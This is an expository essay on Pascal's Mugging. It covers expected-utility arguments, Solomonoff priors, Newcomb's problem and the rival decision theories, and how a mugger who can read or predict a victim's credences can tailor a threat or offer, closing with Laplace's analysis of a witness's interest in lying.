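# Pascal's Mugging when the mugger can read or predict his victim

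## The mugging, the predictor and what the mugger may know

Pascal's Mugging is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain. A stranger demands a small sum and backs the demand with an enormous threat or promise. The victim is almost certain that the stranger is lying. But if he weighs each outcome by its probability, a large enough threat or promise outweighs the small sum however firmly he disbelieves it, so by his own rule he should pay, though few people think he should. Philosophers have discussed the case in journals, and many others have argued about it on internet forums. Some of their disagreements depend on how much the mugger knows about the victim, which the original story barely mentions.

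### Five dollars or 3^^^^3 lives

The case comes from *Pascal's Mugging* (2007) by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence and rationality. Someone asks for five dollars and threatens, if refused, to use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to run a Turing machine (an idealised computer with unlimited memory) that simulates and kills 3^^^^3 people. The mugger's reference to the Matrix implies that our world is a simulation and that he can contact whoever is running it.

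The carets stand for Donald Knuth's up-arrows, a notation for numbers too large to write out. One arrow is an ordinary power, so 3^3 = 3 × 3 × 3 = 27. Two arrows stack powers into a tower, so 3^^3 = 3^(3^3) = 3^27 = 7,625,597,484,987. Three arrows repeat the two-arrow step, so 3^^^3 = 3^^(3^^3), which is a tower of 7,625,597,484,987 threes. A tower of only four threes has about 3.6 trillion digits, while 10^80, Yudkowsky's figure for the atoms in the known universe, has 81. The four-arrow number, 3^^^^3, is the last entry in a list that starts with 3 and has 3^^^3 entries, each later one a tower of threes whose height is the entry before it. Nobody can picture the result, but the mugger only needs to specify it, and the six characters 3^^^^3 do that exactly.

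The name refers to Pascal's Wager, Blaise Pascal's seventeenth-century argument that even a small chance of an infinite reward in heaven makes it worth believing in God. Yudkowsky thinks the wager is easy to answer. For every god who rewards believers, one can imagine another who admits only atheists. Since all the expected rewards are infinite, and infinities are "all the same size", one can argue that they cancel. But two finite expected harms cancel only if they are exactly equal, and when 3^^^^3 lives are at stake, the slightest imbalance outweighs anything else in the victim's life.

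### Why the probability does not shrink fast enough

A person's *credence* in a claim is the probability he gives it. The *expected utility* of an act is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. The standard rule is to choose the act with the highest expected utility. Gwern's *Notes on Pascal's Mugging* illustrates the rule with a fair coin that pays $6 on heads and costs $4 on tails. The bet is worth half of $6 minus half of $4, which is $1, so the agent should take it.

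The mugging fits the same template. Let c be what the victim loses by paying and N the size of the threatened harm, in the same units. Suppose he thinks the harm has probability r if he refuses and s if he pays. Refusing then has an expected utility of −rN and paying has one of −sN − c, so paying has the higher expected utility when (r − s) × N > c. Let p(N) stand for r − s, since the victim's estimate of this difference may well depend on the number he hears. The rule is then to pay if p(N) × N > c.

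So the victim's credence in the mugger's powers isn't quite what matters. What matters is how much he thinks paying would help. One commenter under Yudkowsky's post asked why refusing should make the deaths any more likely than paying would, and another answered that the mugger said so, and that people keep their word more often than chance would dictate. That is a thin reason. Unfortunately a thin reason is all the mugger needs, because any positive p(N) that the victim fixes without regard to N will do. Yudkowsky's own illustration is a decimal point, then as many zeros as the Bible is long, then a 1. Multiply that fraction by 3^^^^3 and the product is, near enough, still 3^^^^3. (A few million zeros make no real dent even in the tower of four threes, with its trillions of digits.)

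Whether a victim's credence falls fast enough to offset a growing threat depends on where credences come from. Yudkowsky was thinking of the Solomonoff prior, a formal version of Occam's razor. It treats each hypothesis as a computer program and gives it a starting probability of about 2^−K, where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Every extra bit halves the probability. Only the program's length counts, and a short program can run for an enormously long time and use an enormous amount of memory. If writing 3^^^^3 took ten more bits than writing 3^^^3, for example, the prior would fall by a factor of about a thousand, while the stakes would rise by a factor that itself needs up-arrows to write down.

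Yudkowsky grants that the mugger's story is more complicated than it sounds in English. The program has to describe a larger world that can run arbitrarily large computations, our own world running inside it, and a mugger in continuing contact with someone outside. This increases K and makes the prior far smaller than one would naively guess. But the increase is fixed, and the mugger can then raise N as far as he likes by adding a few more bits.

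The mathematician Peter de Blanc (2007) proves a theorem about this worry in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*. He considers an agent that gives a positive probability to every computable hypothesis compatible with its evidence, and requires that those probabilities stay above some positive computable function. If the agent's utility function is computable and has no upper or lower limit, the sum that should give an act's expected utility does not converge. The proof picks out a series of hypotheses whose utilities grow about as fast as the busy beaver numbers. These numbers grow faster than any computable function, and so faster than the probabilities can shrink. Infinitely many terms of the sum therefore have a size of at least 1, which prevents it from converging. This result goes further than the mugging, because de Blanc's agent has no expected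 utilities to compare, whereas the mugger's victim gets a clear answer that he dislikes.

One could patch the prior by penalising hypotheses that need a lot of time or memory to compute. Yudkowsky calls this a hack. He points out that, under such a penalty, we should suspect that the galaxies are lights on a painted backdrop, since a backdrop takes much less computation.

Gwern shows what any repair has to achieve by distinguishing three cases, according to how p(N) changes as N grows. If p(N) shrinks more slowly than N grows, a mugger who is refused can succeed by returning with a larger number. If it shrinks in exact proportion, p(N) × N stays constant, so a victim who refuses a small offer will also refuse a large one. If it shrinks faster, large offers are worth less than small ones. On Yudkowsky's account, the Solomonoff prior puts the victim in the first case, where a larger number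 always works.

Yudkowsky posed the case as a problem for an AI that reasons in this way, since a machine that simply follows its rule would not dismiss the mugger as a person does. He had no solution in 2007, but said he would sooner question his grasp of rationality than hand over the five dollars. Gwern notes that a mugger who can extract a wallet this way can also extract a lifetime of service to a cult, or help with bombing a building.

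### Omega and Newcomb's problem

This mugger names a big number and waits, and nothing in the story suggests that he has any insight into his victim. Omega, a stock character in decision theory, knows much more about the person he is dealing with. He usually appears in Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969 and named after the physicist William Newcomb.

*Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality*, by Yudkowsky, describes Omega, a superintelligence from another galaxy who sets two boxes in front of a person and flies away. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The person may take both boxes or only box B. Omega put the million in box B if and only if he predicted the person would take box B alone, and he has been right on all 100 occasions so far.

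| | Omega predicted one box | Omega predicted two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take only box B | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Three decision rules lead to different choices in cases like this one. The differences can be calculated using the version in *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017), where the predictor is right 99% of the time.

*Causal decision theory* evaluates an act by what it causes. Omega has gone, and nothing the chooser does now can change what is in box B. If she thinks it is full with probability q, taking it alone is worth q × $1,000,000. Taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more whatever q is, so a chooser who follows causal decision theory takes both.

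*Evidential decision theory* judges an act by what it is evidence for. Taking one box is strong evidence that Omega predicted it, so one box is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000, or $990,000. Taking both is worth 0.01 × $1,000,000 plus the $1,000 in box A, or $11,000, so an evidential decision theorist takes one box.

*Functional decision theory*, which Yudkowsky and Soares propose, judges an act by what would follow if the agent's decision procedure chose it wherever that procedure is run or predicted. Omega made his forecast by modelling the chooser, so her procedure has in effect run twice, once in his model and once in her head. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the two runs to two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe, which must give the same answer to the same sum. If her procedure yields "one box", Omega's model very probably did too. The expected payoffs are again $990,000 for taking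 one box and $11,000 for taking both, so she takes one.

Evidential and functional theorists disagree about correlations that involve no prediction. In one example, smoking is harmless, but an arterial lesion both makes people love smoking and gives them cancer. An evidential theorist who likes to smoke gives it up, because smoking would be evidence that she has the lesion. A causal theorist smokes. A functional theorist also smokes, because the lesion does not model anyone's reasoning and so does not depend on the output of her decision procedure.

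The right choice in Newcomb's problem remains in dispute. The critical review *On Functional Decision Theory* holds that taking both boxes is rational because it guarantees $1,000 more than taking one, even though nearly everyone who irrationally takes one box leaves with a million. On this view, Omega rewards irrationality. Yudkowsky replies that Omega rewards a predicted choice, whatever reasoning led to it, so the million is open to anyone willing to leave box A alone. But functional decision theory, which he defends, requires working out what would follow if a fixed procedure gave an output that it does not in fact give, which is a bit like asking what would follow if 7 + 5 were 13. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that nobody has a satisfactory account of how to do this.

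The mugging will not settle that dispute, but the original story can be analysed without settling it. Yudkowsky and Soares observe that the three theories agree whenever events correlate with a choice only because the choice causes them. Yudkowsky's mugger hears the answer and then either carries out his threat or doesn't. Under all three theories, the victim should therefore pay if p(N) × N > c, and he is equally vulnerable under each. The theories can disagree about a mugging only if someone acts on a prediction of what the victim will do.

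### Acts and policies

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* explains that causal theorists can agree with their opponents that it is rational to cultivate a disposition to take one box before Omega makes his prediction, while still holding that the act of taking one box is irrational when the time comes. This separates the evaluation of an act from the evaluation of a policy. An act is done on a single occasion, whereas a policy is a rule that fixes what one does in every situation of a kind or, more formally, a mapping from what one observes to what one does.

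The two differ sharply in Parfit's hitchhiker, another of the cases that Yudkowsky and Soares use. A traveller is dying in the desert. A driver will take him to the city only if he will pay her $1,000 on arrival, and she can tell with 99% accuracy whether he is lying when he promises to pay. Once he is safe in the city, paying would cost him $1,000 and gain him nothing, so causal and evidential theorists both keep the money.

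If we instead compare policies and count death as a loss of $1,000,000, a traveller whose policy is to pay loses 0.99 × $1,000 plus 0.01 × $1,000,000 on average, which is $10,990. A traveller whose policy is to promise and then not pay loses 0.99 × $1,000,000 on average, or $990,000, because the driver can nearly always tell he won't pay and drives on. Functional theorists pay, and in the version of the theory that Yudkowsky and Soares prefer, the agent chooses among policies directly.

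In the mugging, the victim's act is handing over five dollars tonight, and his policy is to pay anyone whose threat is large enough. A mugger who can predict that policy knows in advance whether the mugging is worth attempting, while one who sees only the act learns of it when he is paid.

### What the story leaves open

Versions of the mugging differ in whether the victim hears the stakes before he settles on a credence. Yudkowsky's mugger states his number first, so the victim can take its size into account. In Bostrom's short dialogue *Pascal's mugging* (2009), the mugger gets Pascal to state a probability before naming the payoff. Baumann replies in *Counting on numbers* (2009) that Pascal's credence should fall as the promised sum rises, which is an objection to fixing the credence before the sum is known.

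The mugger may not learn the victim's credence at all. If he has to ask for it, the victim can keep quiet or lie, but neither defence works if the mugger can read the victim's mind. He might know only what the victim thinks of one particular offer, or he might know the whole of p(N) and so be able to search it for a stake at which p(N) × N exceeds c, if there is one.

Predicting a victim's choice is different from reading his credences. Someone can calculate that he ought to pay and still refuse, as Yudkowsky says he himself would. A mugger who knew all of that person's probabilities and assumed he would act on them would guess wrong. A mugger might also predict the choice without knowing any credences, by looking at how similar people behaved in the past. If he keeps his prediction to himself and makes the same demand of everyone, it gives the victim no new reason to pay or refuse. A *responsive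 mugger*, by contrast, decides whether to make his demand by predicting whether the victim would pay.

Finally, the mugger may have acted before the victim chooses. With an ordinary threat, the mugger acts after the victim answers. In Newcomb's problem, Omega has already filled box B or left it empty by the time the player chooses. A mugger could likewise have already killed or spared his hostages based on a forecast of the victim's choice. Counterfactual mugging has the same structure. Omega asks the player for money after a lost coin toss, and would have rewarded a win only if he expected the player to pay after a loss.

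Calling a mugger "all-knowing" can mean that he knows the victim's credences without asking, can predict the victim's choice, or has already acted on such a prediction. A reply that works against a mugger who is all-knowing in one of these senses may fail against one who is all-knowing in another.

A mugger who can predict his victim does not necessarily have the power to carry out his threat. The wiki of LessWrong, the forum that hosts much of this discussion, describes Omega as a perfect or almost perfect predictor who is super-powerful only in some thought experiments. To predict whether one person will hand over five dollars, a mugger has to understand one brain, and an observant con artist might do it fairly well. But to simulate 3^^^^3 people, he would need a computer too large for any universe like ours. A correct prediction is therefore some evidence that he is unusual, but very weak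 evidence that he can do what he threatens.

The mugger's honesty is a further assumption. People who write about Omega generally take his word for everything, and the forum post *Omega lies* points out that this is odd even in the standard cases. If Omega predicts by simulating the chooser, the simulated chooser is told that the decision about the boxes is already made, which at that moment is false. Assuming honesty does little harm in Newcomb's problem, because the payoffs are modest and Omega has a track record. In the mugging, however, it removes the tiny probabilities from the problem. If the mugger never lies and is not mistaken, he is a *genuine mugger*, one who has the power he claims and will do what he says, and the victim is choosing between five dollars and the all but certain deaths of 3^^^^3 people.

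## An offer fitted to the victim's probabilities

In Bostrom's *Pascal's Mugging*, the mugger twice asks Pascal for a probability and then names a reward large enough to make the deal look good. The first time, Pascal spots the flaw and keeps his money. The second time, the mugger asks a different question but multiplies in the same way, and Pascal hands over his wallet.

### Pascal's two answers

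The mugger has forgotten to bring a gun, so he has to bargain. He promises to bring double the wallet's value to Pascal's house the next day, then raises the offer to ten times its value, but Pascal refuses both offers. The mugger asks how likely Pascal thinks he is to keep his promise. Pascal guesses 1 in 1,000, so the mugger offers 2,000 times the wallet's value. On those figures, Pascal would give up the wallet for an expected return of twice its value.

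Pascal replies that the wallet holds 10 livres, and that 1 in 1,000 was roughly his credence in a promise to bring 100. He thinks the mugger is much less likely to bring 20,000, and doubts that the mugger has that much. So the mugger has multiplied the payoff of the larger offer by Pascal's credence in the smaller one. The larger offer breaks even at 1 in 2,000, so Pascal is right to refuse it if his credence in it is less than half as high as for the smaller one.

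The mugger then gets Pascal to confirm that he maximises expected utility, that he measures utility in happy days of life, that 2,000 such days are exactly twice as good for him as 1,000, and that his utility has no upper limit. A victim thinking about money could have said that his last thousand livres would mean less to him than his first. The mugger also claims magical powers that let him deliver any finite amount of utility, so Pascal can no longer object that the mugger is too poor to pay. Pascal puts the probability of these powers at one in a quadrillion, or 10^−15.

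The mugger asks how likely it is that he has these powers and will use them to keep any promise he makes Pascal that night, however extravagant. Pascal supposes that if the powers are real, the rest is not so unlikely, and answers 1 in 10 quadrillion, or 10^−16. His 10 livres are worth one happy day to him, which the mugger calls 1 Util, so a promise of 10 quadrillion happy days would break even. The mugger promises 1,000 quadrillion, or 10^18, which gives Pascal an expected 100 Utils in exchange for 1. Pascal can find no flaw in the mathematics and hands over his wallet.

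The important word in the question is "any". Let E be the hypothesis that the mugger would deliver on whatever he promised. If E is true, he would keep a promise of ten days, 10^18 days or 3^^^^3 days, so Pascal's credence that he would keep a particular promise can't be lower than his credence in E. Since Pascal also expects no magic if he keeps his wallet, p(N) is at least 10^−16 for every N. Pascal's answer therefore commits him to a lower limit on p(N) before the mugger names N, and the mugger can then choose N to suit that limit. His earlier answer of 1 in 1,000 set no such limit, because he was thinking of one modest promise.

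This argument has a gap, because p(N) is Pascal's probability after he hears the number, and the lower limit holds only if hearing it doesn't reduce his credence in E. Pascal never considers that a promise of 10^18 days might be evidence about the sort of person who makes it.

### Could Pascal have said zero?

When Pascal turned down the 20,000 livres, he said his credence fell as the promise grew. Suppose it keeps falling towards zero as the promises get larger. His credence in E can't be higher than his credence in any one of those promises, so it must be zero. If he had applied his earlier reasoning to every larger promise, the consistent answer would have been "zero", and the mugger would have had no positive probability to multiply by a payoff.

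A victim who uses the Solomonoff prior can't give that answer. A program of fixed length can describe a mugger whose outside patron carries out whatever number comes up in the conversation, so E gets a positive starting probability, and nothing Pascal has seen in the alley rules E out.

Gwern's *Notes on Pascal's Mugging* argues that Pascal had no such probability to give. Baumann had called a probability independent of the offer "extremely implausible", and Gwern tries to find firmer grounds for rejecting it. One of his arguments is that there are infinitely many possible offers, each with a non-zero chance of payment, and that infinitely many non-zero terms would have to sum to 1 or infinity, both of which are ridiculous. This argument fails because such a sum can be any positive number (1/4 + 1/8 + 1/16 + ... is 1/2, for example). Pascal also has no reason to add these chances, since they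 overlap. A mugger who would deliver a thousand days would presumably also deliver ten.

In another argument, Gwern treats every possible mugger as a computer program that either delivers or reneges. Asking what fraction of these programs would deliver is then like asking what fraction of all programs eventually halt. No algorithm can compute that second fraction, which is called Chaitin's constant. Gwern concludes that a decision procedure shouldn't require a probability in advance, so Pascal's probability has to depend on the details of the offer.

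But the mugger only needs a positive number that is definitely below this fraction, and he can get one by running programs and keeping a weighted count of those that have halted. As he runs more programs for longer, the count approaches Chaitin's constant from below. Gwern himself says that a partial computation leads to mistakes when the reward is very close to the break-even point, but Bostrom's mugger offers a hundred times the break-even reward, which leaves him plenty of room for error. So Pascal still has to choose between giving E no credence at all and accepting a lower limit that the mugger can use.

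### When the mugger needs to know the credences

Pascal should pay if N × p(N) > c. Whether the mugger has to learn anything about him first depends on how that product changes as N grows and where, if anywhere, it exceeds c.

If N × p(N) never exceeds c, there is no offer the victim ought to accept, whether the mugger speaks first, asks for a probability first or reads the victim's mind. Some people hope to meet this condition by adopting a prior like the one described in the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Pascal's Mugging*, in which the chance that someone will have the power to affect 10^n people is roughly 1 in 10^n. Such a prior keeps the product constant, but the constant must also be no higher than c. Otherwise, the victim should have paid at the start.

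Now suppose that N × p(N) grows without limit. Pascal's product does, because it is at least N/10^16. The same is true of a more suspicious victim whose credence falls as a/√N for some constant a. His product is a√N, which exceeds c when N is greater than c²/a². If c = 1 and a = 0.001, any N above a million is enough. A commenter under Yudkowsky's post gives a more extreme example, in which someone assigns probability 1 − 1/√(3^^^3) to the mugger lying and the expected number of deaths is still √(3^^^3).

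A mugger who meets one of these victims doesn't need to question him. He can name 3^^^^3 without knowing the value of a, and the product of the two will exceed c unless a is almost unimaginably small. Pascal was just as vulnerable before Bostrom's mugger asked him anything, but asking helps the mugger because Pascal finds it hard to argue with numbers he supplied himself, and a promise of 10^18 days is enough.

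Knowing the victim's probabilities helps the mugger most when N × p(N) exceeds c for only some values of N. One commenter under Yudkowsky's post describes how he would react to a demand for $5,000. A threat to kill one person would worry him, a threat to kill ten would worry him very slightly less, and a threat to kill 1,000 about ten times less. He would ignore a threat to kill a million. He concludes that the credibility of a threat falls faster than its size grows. That may be true eventually, but if his worry measures credibility, his credence falls by a factor of ten between one death and 1,000 while the stakes rise by a factor of 1,000, so N × p(N) becomes a hundred times larger. A mugger who knew this would threaten something close to 1,000 deaths rather than a million.

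*What is so wrong with the dogmatic solution to recklessness*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, defends priors that penalise very large utilities, but concedes that someone with such a prior may still accept some long-shot gambles. In an invented example of this, c = 1 and the victim's credence is 1 in 1,000 for every N up to 5,000. Above that, the credence falls with the square of N, so doubling the offer divides it by four.

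| N | p(N) | N × p(N) | Should he pay 1? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.001 | 0.5 | No |
| 2,000 | 0.001 | 2 | Yes |
| 5,000 | 0.001 | 5 | Yes |
| 10,000 | 0.00025 | 2.5 | Yes |
| 100,000 | 0.0000025 | 0.25 | No |

This victim should pay if N is between 1,000 and 25,000, and otherwise refuse, so an opening offer of 3^^^^3 would fail. If the mugger has only one attempt, he needs to know roughly where the range is, or be lucky. If he has several, he can start low and raise the offer until the victim accepts, although each refused offer may make the victim more suspicious. Bostrom's mugger does this at first. Pascal's answer of 1 in 1,000 helps him a little, because it rules out promises between ten and 1,000 times the wallet, as long as Pascal's credence doesn't rise with the size of the promise.

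A mugger who knows the range might also try to split up his demand. Gwern imagines one who wants $20 but asks for a penny and says he will ask 1,999 more times. If the victim's credence falls faster than the reward rises, he may accept every small deal and still reject the large one. The victim in the table would refuse to pay 20 for a promise of 100,000, which is worth only 0.25 to him. But if the mugger offers twenty separate deals that each cost 1 and promise 5,000, each seems worth 5. Gwern takes this inconsistency as a reason to prefer credences that fall in exact proportion to the reward.

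The victim can protect himself more simply by adding up what the mugger owes him. Suppose all the rewards fall due tomorrow and the mugger will pay either everything or nothing. After one deal the mugger owes 5,000, and the promise is worth 5. After two he owes 10,000, but the victim's credence that the mugger will pay has fallen to 0.00025, so the whole promise is worth 2.5. The second deal costs the victim 1 and halves the value of what he is owed, so he should stop after the first.

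### Keeping the number secret

Pascal could have refused to answer. A commenter under Yudkowsky's post warns that merely putting a specific probability on such a threat exposes a person to infinite risk, which suggests keeping quiet. That is good advice for the victim in the table if the mugger has no other way to learn his probabilities, but it doesn't help Pascal. Having the credence is enough to expose him, and the mugger could have promised 3^^^^3 days without asking any questions.

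Lying about his credence can help or hurt the victim. Suppose Pascal says 10^−30 when he really thinks 10^−16. The mugger again offers a hundred times the break-even amount, which is now 10^32 days. At Pascal's real credence, that offer is worth 10^16 Utils, so he has even more reason to pay than before. He would have done better to overstate his credence. If he had said 1 in 10, the mugger would have offered 1,000 days and Pascal could have refused, unless the mugger then raised the offer. The victim in the table should instead understate his credence. If he says one in a million, the mugger will offer 100 million days, which is far outside the range in which he ought to pay.

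None of this works if the mugger can find out the probability for himself. He might read it from the victim's brain, but calculating it may be easier. If the victim sets his credences by a fixed procedure, anyone who knows the procedure and the victim's evidence can do the same calculation. An exchange under Yudkowsky's post shows why an ideal reasoner has this weakness. A commenter objects that if the mugger can make up the number 3^^^^3, the victim can make up the probability 1/3^^^^3 in reply. Yudkowsky answers that we can't set a probability to whatever we like, and that "we have to calculate it". But if the victim has to calculate the probability, the mugger can calculate it too, given enough time and computing power.

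Real people are perhaps harder to read, because they may have no settled credence. Pascal's "one in 10 quadrillion" sounds like a number he made up when someone asked. A mugger could still work out what Pascal would say if asked, but that number may be a poor guide to what Pascal would do. A victim who has definite credences and always acts on them can't protect himself from this kind of mugger by keeping them secret. He is safe only if N × p(N) never exceeds c.

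### A threat that sets its own size

A mugger can fit a threat to the victim's credences without knowing what they are. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post demands five dollars and threatens a harm equal to twice the cost of paying, divided by the probability that the threat is true. The commenter was replying to Yudkowsky, who had just welcomed the idea of penalising claims to control the fates of a great many people. The commenter mentions neither people nor any large number in the threat, so it isn't obvious what such a penalty would apply to.

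Suppose the mugger will do nothing to a victim who pays, so that the probability p that the threat is true equals p(N). The threatened harm is N = 2c/p, so the expected harm is pN = 2c, which is more than c whatever p is. The victim seems to have to pay no matter how little he believes the threat, because a smaller p makes the threatened harm larger.

But p also depends on N. If the victim divides 2c by his credence p to get N, and then estimates how likely the mugger is to do that much harm, he has to get p again. So he needs a value of N for which N × p(N) = 2c.

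If p is constant, the mugger only has to threaten a harm greater than the cost of paying divided by p. With Pascal's probability of 10^−16 and a cost of 1, a threatened harm of 2 × 10^16 gives an expected loss of 2, so Pascal should pay.

If p = a/√N, we can replace N with 2c/p:

p = a/√(2c/p) = a√p/√(2c)

Dividing both sides by √p gives √p = a/√(2c), so

p = a²/2c, and N = 2c/p = 4c²/a².

With c = 1 and a = 0.001, p is 1 in 2 million and N is 4 million. This matches the original formula, since the square root of 4 million is 2,000, and 0.001 divided by 2,000 is 1 in 2 million. This victim should pay as well.

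The result is different if p is never more than k/N, where k is less than 2c. Replacing N with 2c/p gives p ≤ (k/2c) × p. Since k/2c is less than 1, no positive p satisfies this, which leaves only p = 0. The mugger's formula then divides by zero, so he hasn't specified any harm. The victim can therefore refuse without claiming to be certain about anyone's magical powers.

This protection has to cover small harms as well as enormous ones, as a reply to the comment shows. Its writer would rather lose twenty dollars than be kicked very hard in the groin, and thinks that someone standing close enough who tried to kick him would succeed more than half the time. If p is 1/2, the formula gives a harm of 4c, or twenty dollars' worth when the mugger demands five. A kick is worse than that for this writer, so the mugger can carry out the threat by kicking him. Another reader adds that by this point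 it is just a regular mugging. A victim who dismisses magic might therefore still find a consistent credence, because the man in front of him looks violent.

The mugger could also use a multiple other than "twice". If p(N) changes smoothly with N, the product N × p(N) starts at zero when N is zero and passes through every value up to its maximum. A threat of m times the cost c, divided by p, then has a consistent solution whenever that maximum is at least m × c. If the product peaks at 1.5c, "twice" fails but "1.2 times" works. So this form of threat works only on people who ought to accept some plain offer too, though it saves the mugger from having to find that offer himself.

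A mugger who knew nothing about the victim in the table would probably name a number outside the range, but with the self-referring threat, the victim does the search himself. Two harms satisfy N × p(N) = 2, namely 2,000, where his credence is 0.001, and 12,500, where it is 0.00016. He should pay in either case.

He may not find either of them. Suppose he guesses p, works out the harm, revises his credence for a harm of that size, and repeats. If he starts from 1 in 5,000, the harm is 10,000 in the first round and 8,000 in the second, and it soon settles at 2,000. If he starts from 1 in 10,000, the harm is 20,000, then 32,000, and it keeps growing while his credence shrinks towards zero. The same person, with the same credences about every specific threat, could therefore end up paying or refusing depending on his first guess. A mugger who can read p(N) would avoid this risk by saying "5,000".

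Suppose a victim's credence is exactly c/N over the range he considers. Each round of this procedure halves his credence and doubles the harm, so he never reaches an answer. He doesn't need one, because in every round the harm multiplied by his credence in a harm of that size is exactly c, which is not enough to make him pay. The product seems large enough only if he multiplies the new harm by his credence from the previous round. The mugger invited Pascal to make the same mistake when he applied a credence in 100 livres to 20,000.

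Some self-referring threats have no solution for anyone. Another commenter under Yudkowsky's post proposes a threat infinitely worse than the greatest threat anyone could state in one minute. Since the proposal takes only a few seconds to say, any harm it described could be stated within a minute, and would therefore have to be infinitely worse than itself. The commenter compares this with Berry's paradox, which concerns phrases such as "the smallest number that nobody can name in under twenty words", which would itself name the number in fewer than twenty. The commenter suspects that a mugger could make an infinite and incalculable threat in this way, but it seems more natural to say that the mugger hasn't threatened anything in particular.

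### Declining to calculate

If the size of the harm depends on the victim's probability, he might be able to escape by never working one out. That depends on which probability the mugger means, and the comment doesn't specify. If he means the credence the victim actually has, and the victim has none, the threat is empty. But if he means the credence the victim would reach by thinking about it, or the probability the evidence supports, the harm has a definite size even if the victim never works out a probability.

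Someone who declines to calculate still has to decide what to do with his five dollars. One commenter under Yudkowsky's post suggests setting a limit in advance on how long we think about Matrix scenarios, since our time is finite and we could think about them forever. Someone doubts in a reply that this solves the mugging in particular. The doubt seems justified, because Pascal has to do only one multiplication, which he finishes before he can decide to stop thinking about it.

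A different commenter points out that a victim whose product N × p(N) has no limit may also be wrong about how to respond to such threats, and that thinking about them makes him less likely to be wrong. With stakes this large, even a minute improvement in his judgement has more expected value than anything else he could do, so he should spend all his time on the question. The commenter presents this as another version of the mugging, and it does have the same structure, except that the victim gives up his time instead of his wallet. Such a victim can't use his own rule of maximising expected utility to justify declining to calculate. He could still decline out of habit or good sense, but he would no longer be following that rule.

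### When each side calculates the other

A victim who knows that the mugger has read his credences may find this suspicious and lower them. Suppose Pascal thinks that a real benefactor would be less likely than a fraud to check how much he needs to promise, so he divides his credence by 100. It is now 10^−18, and the promise of 10^18 days is worth exactly 1 Util, which is no more than the wallet is worth. But the mugger can read this new credence too, and he will promise 10^20 days.

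Pascal should adjust only once for the fact that the mugger chose his offer knowing how Pascal would react to it, including how he would react to offers chosen in this way. Pascal might reply that the mugger has now allowed for his suspicion, which is more suspicious still, and divide his credence by 100 again. If he kept doing this, his credence would sink towards zero and no offer would ever be good enough, but he would be counting the same evidence each time. After a single adjustment he has a definite credence for each N, and the mugger can again look for an N at which the product exceeds c. Whatever number Pascal divides by, a large enough N will still work. For the victim in the table, a single adjustment may be enough, because his product never rises above 5. If he divides his credence by five or more, he should not accept any offer.

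A worse problem arises if each of them tries to run the other's reasoning step by step. The mugger might consider one number after another, simulate the victim's response to each, and name the first that would get him paid. The victim, on hearing a number, simulates the mugger to find out why he chose it. The simulated mugger then simulates the victim, who simulates the mugger, and so on, so neither calculation finishes.

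In practice, one of them has to stop simulating the other. If the victim gives up after ten rounds and the mugger can run eleven, the mugger learns the victim's final answer before he makes his offer. If the victim can look further ahead, he learns how the mugger chooses N, but he still has to respond to the number he hears, and this knowledge helps him only if it lowers p(N). If the victim can establish that N × p(N) is at most c for every N, however the mugger chooses it, he can refuse without simulating anyone.

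## What the size of the claim reveals about the mugger

A victim who hopes to show that N × p(N) never exceeds c can start by asking why the mugger chose his number. If enormous numbers come mainly from people who want to win the argument, the size of the claim is evidence against it, and p(N) might fall fast enough to keep the product at or below c.

### Why 3^^^3 and not 1967?

In a comment on Yudkowsky's *Pascal's Mugging*, Polymeron traces the problem to the assumption that each mugger has his own story and motive when he picks a number, and isn't responding to the victim or to other muggers. Polymeron thinks a larger number still makes a lie more likely, but one of these muggers could happen to name a number so large that the victim should pay, even though he would almost certainly get nothing for his money.

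Those muggers would not be exploiting him, because they didn't choose the number for its effect on him. The mugging feels like a swindle because the mugger can raise the number, or come back tomorrow, knowing how his victim reasons. Polymeron argues that the victim should take this into account too. He can ask why the mugger said 3^^^3 and not 1967. The mugger probably knows or guesses that his victim multiplies probabilities by stakes, and picked a number to overwhelm the calculation. A threat of 4^^^4 or a second visit would be even more suspicious.

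On this argument, the mugger's knowledge of his victim counts against him. Bostrom's mugger promised Pascal exactly a hundred times the break-even amount, and such a close fit suggests that he chose the amount by working backwards from Pascal's credences.

Polymeron proposes that suspicion grows faster than the stakes, so that beyond some number every larger claim is a bad deal. The probability that the mugger is lying can't keep pace with the size of the claim, N, because it can't exceed 1. For the proposal to work, the probability that the mugger is telling the truth must shrink faster than N grows. Polymeron put a question mark after "proportionally" and asked for criticism.

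Another commenter reaches a similar suspicion from the Solomonoff prior. The simplicity of 3^^^^3 keeps up the prior probability of a genuine threat, but it also makes a false threat more likely, because a philosopher lying for money would also want a number that is easy to specify. The victim should multiply the stakes by the probability of a genuine threat after accounting for this, which the prior alone doesn't determine. The commenter adds that if the product is still large, paying is probably right.

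### Laplace's urn

In *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (1814), Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out how much a witness's interest in lying should count. He used what we now call Bayes' rule, which multiplies the prior probability that a hypothesis is true by how probable the evidence would be in that case, does the same for the hypothesis being false, and compares the two results.

Someone draws one number from an urn that holds a thousand. A witness who lies one time in ten announces that it was 79. The chance that 79 came up and the witness says so is 1/1,000 × 9/10, or 9/10,000. For the announcement to be a lie, another number must have come up (999/1,000), the witness must be lying (1/10), and he must have picked 79 from the 999 numbers he could falsely name (1/999). Those multiply to 1/10,000. The announcement is therefore true with probability 9/10, the same as an ordinary report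 from this witness, because a liar was as unlikely to name 79 as it was to be drawn.

Suppose the witness has a stake on 79, so that if he lies he has a 1/9 chance of naming it. The chance that he falsely announces 79 rises to 111/10,000, and the probability that he is telling the truth falls to 9/120, or 7.5%. If a liar were certain to say 79, that probability would be 9/1,008, a little under 1%. Laplace gets the same fraction for an urn with one white ball and 999 black ones, where a witness who lies about seeing a black ball can only say "white".

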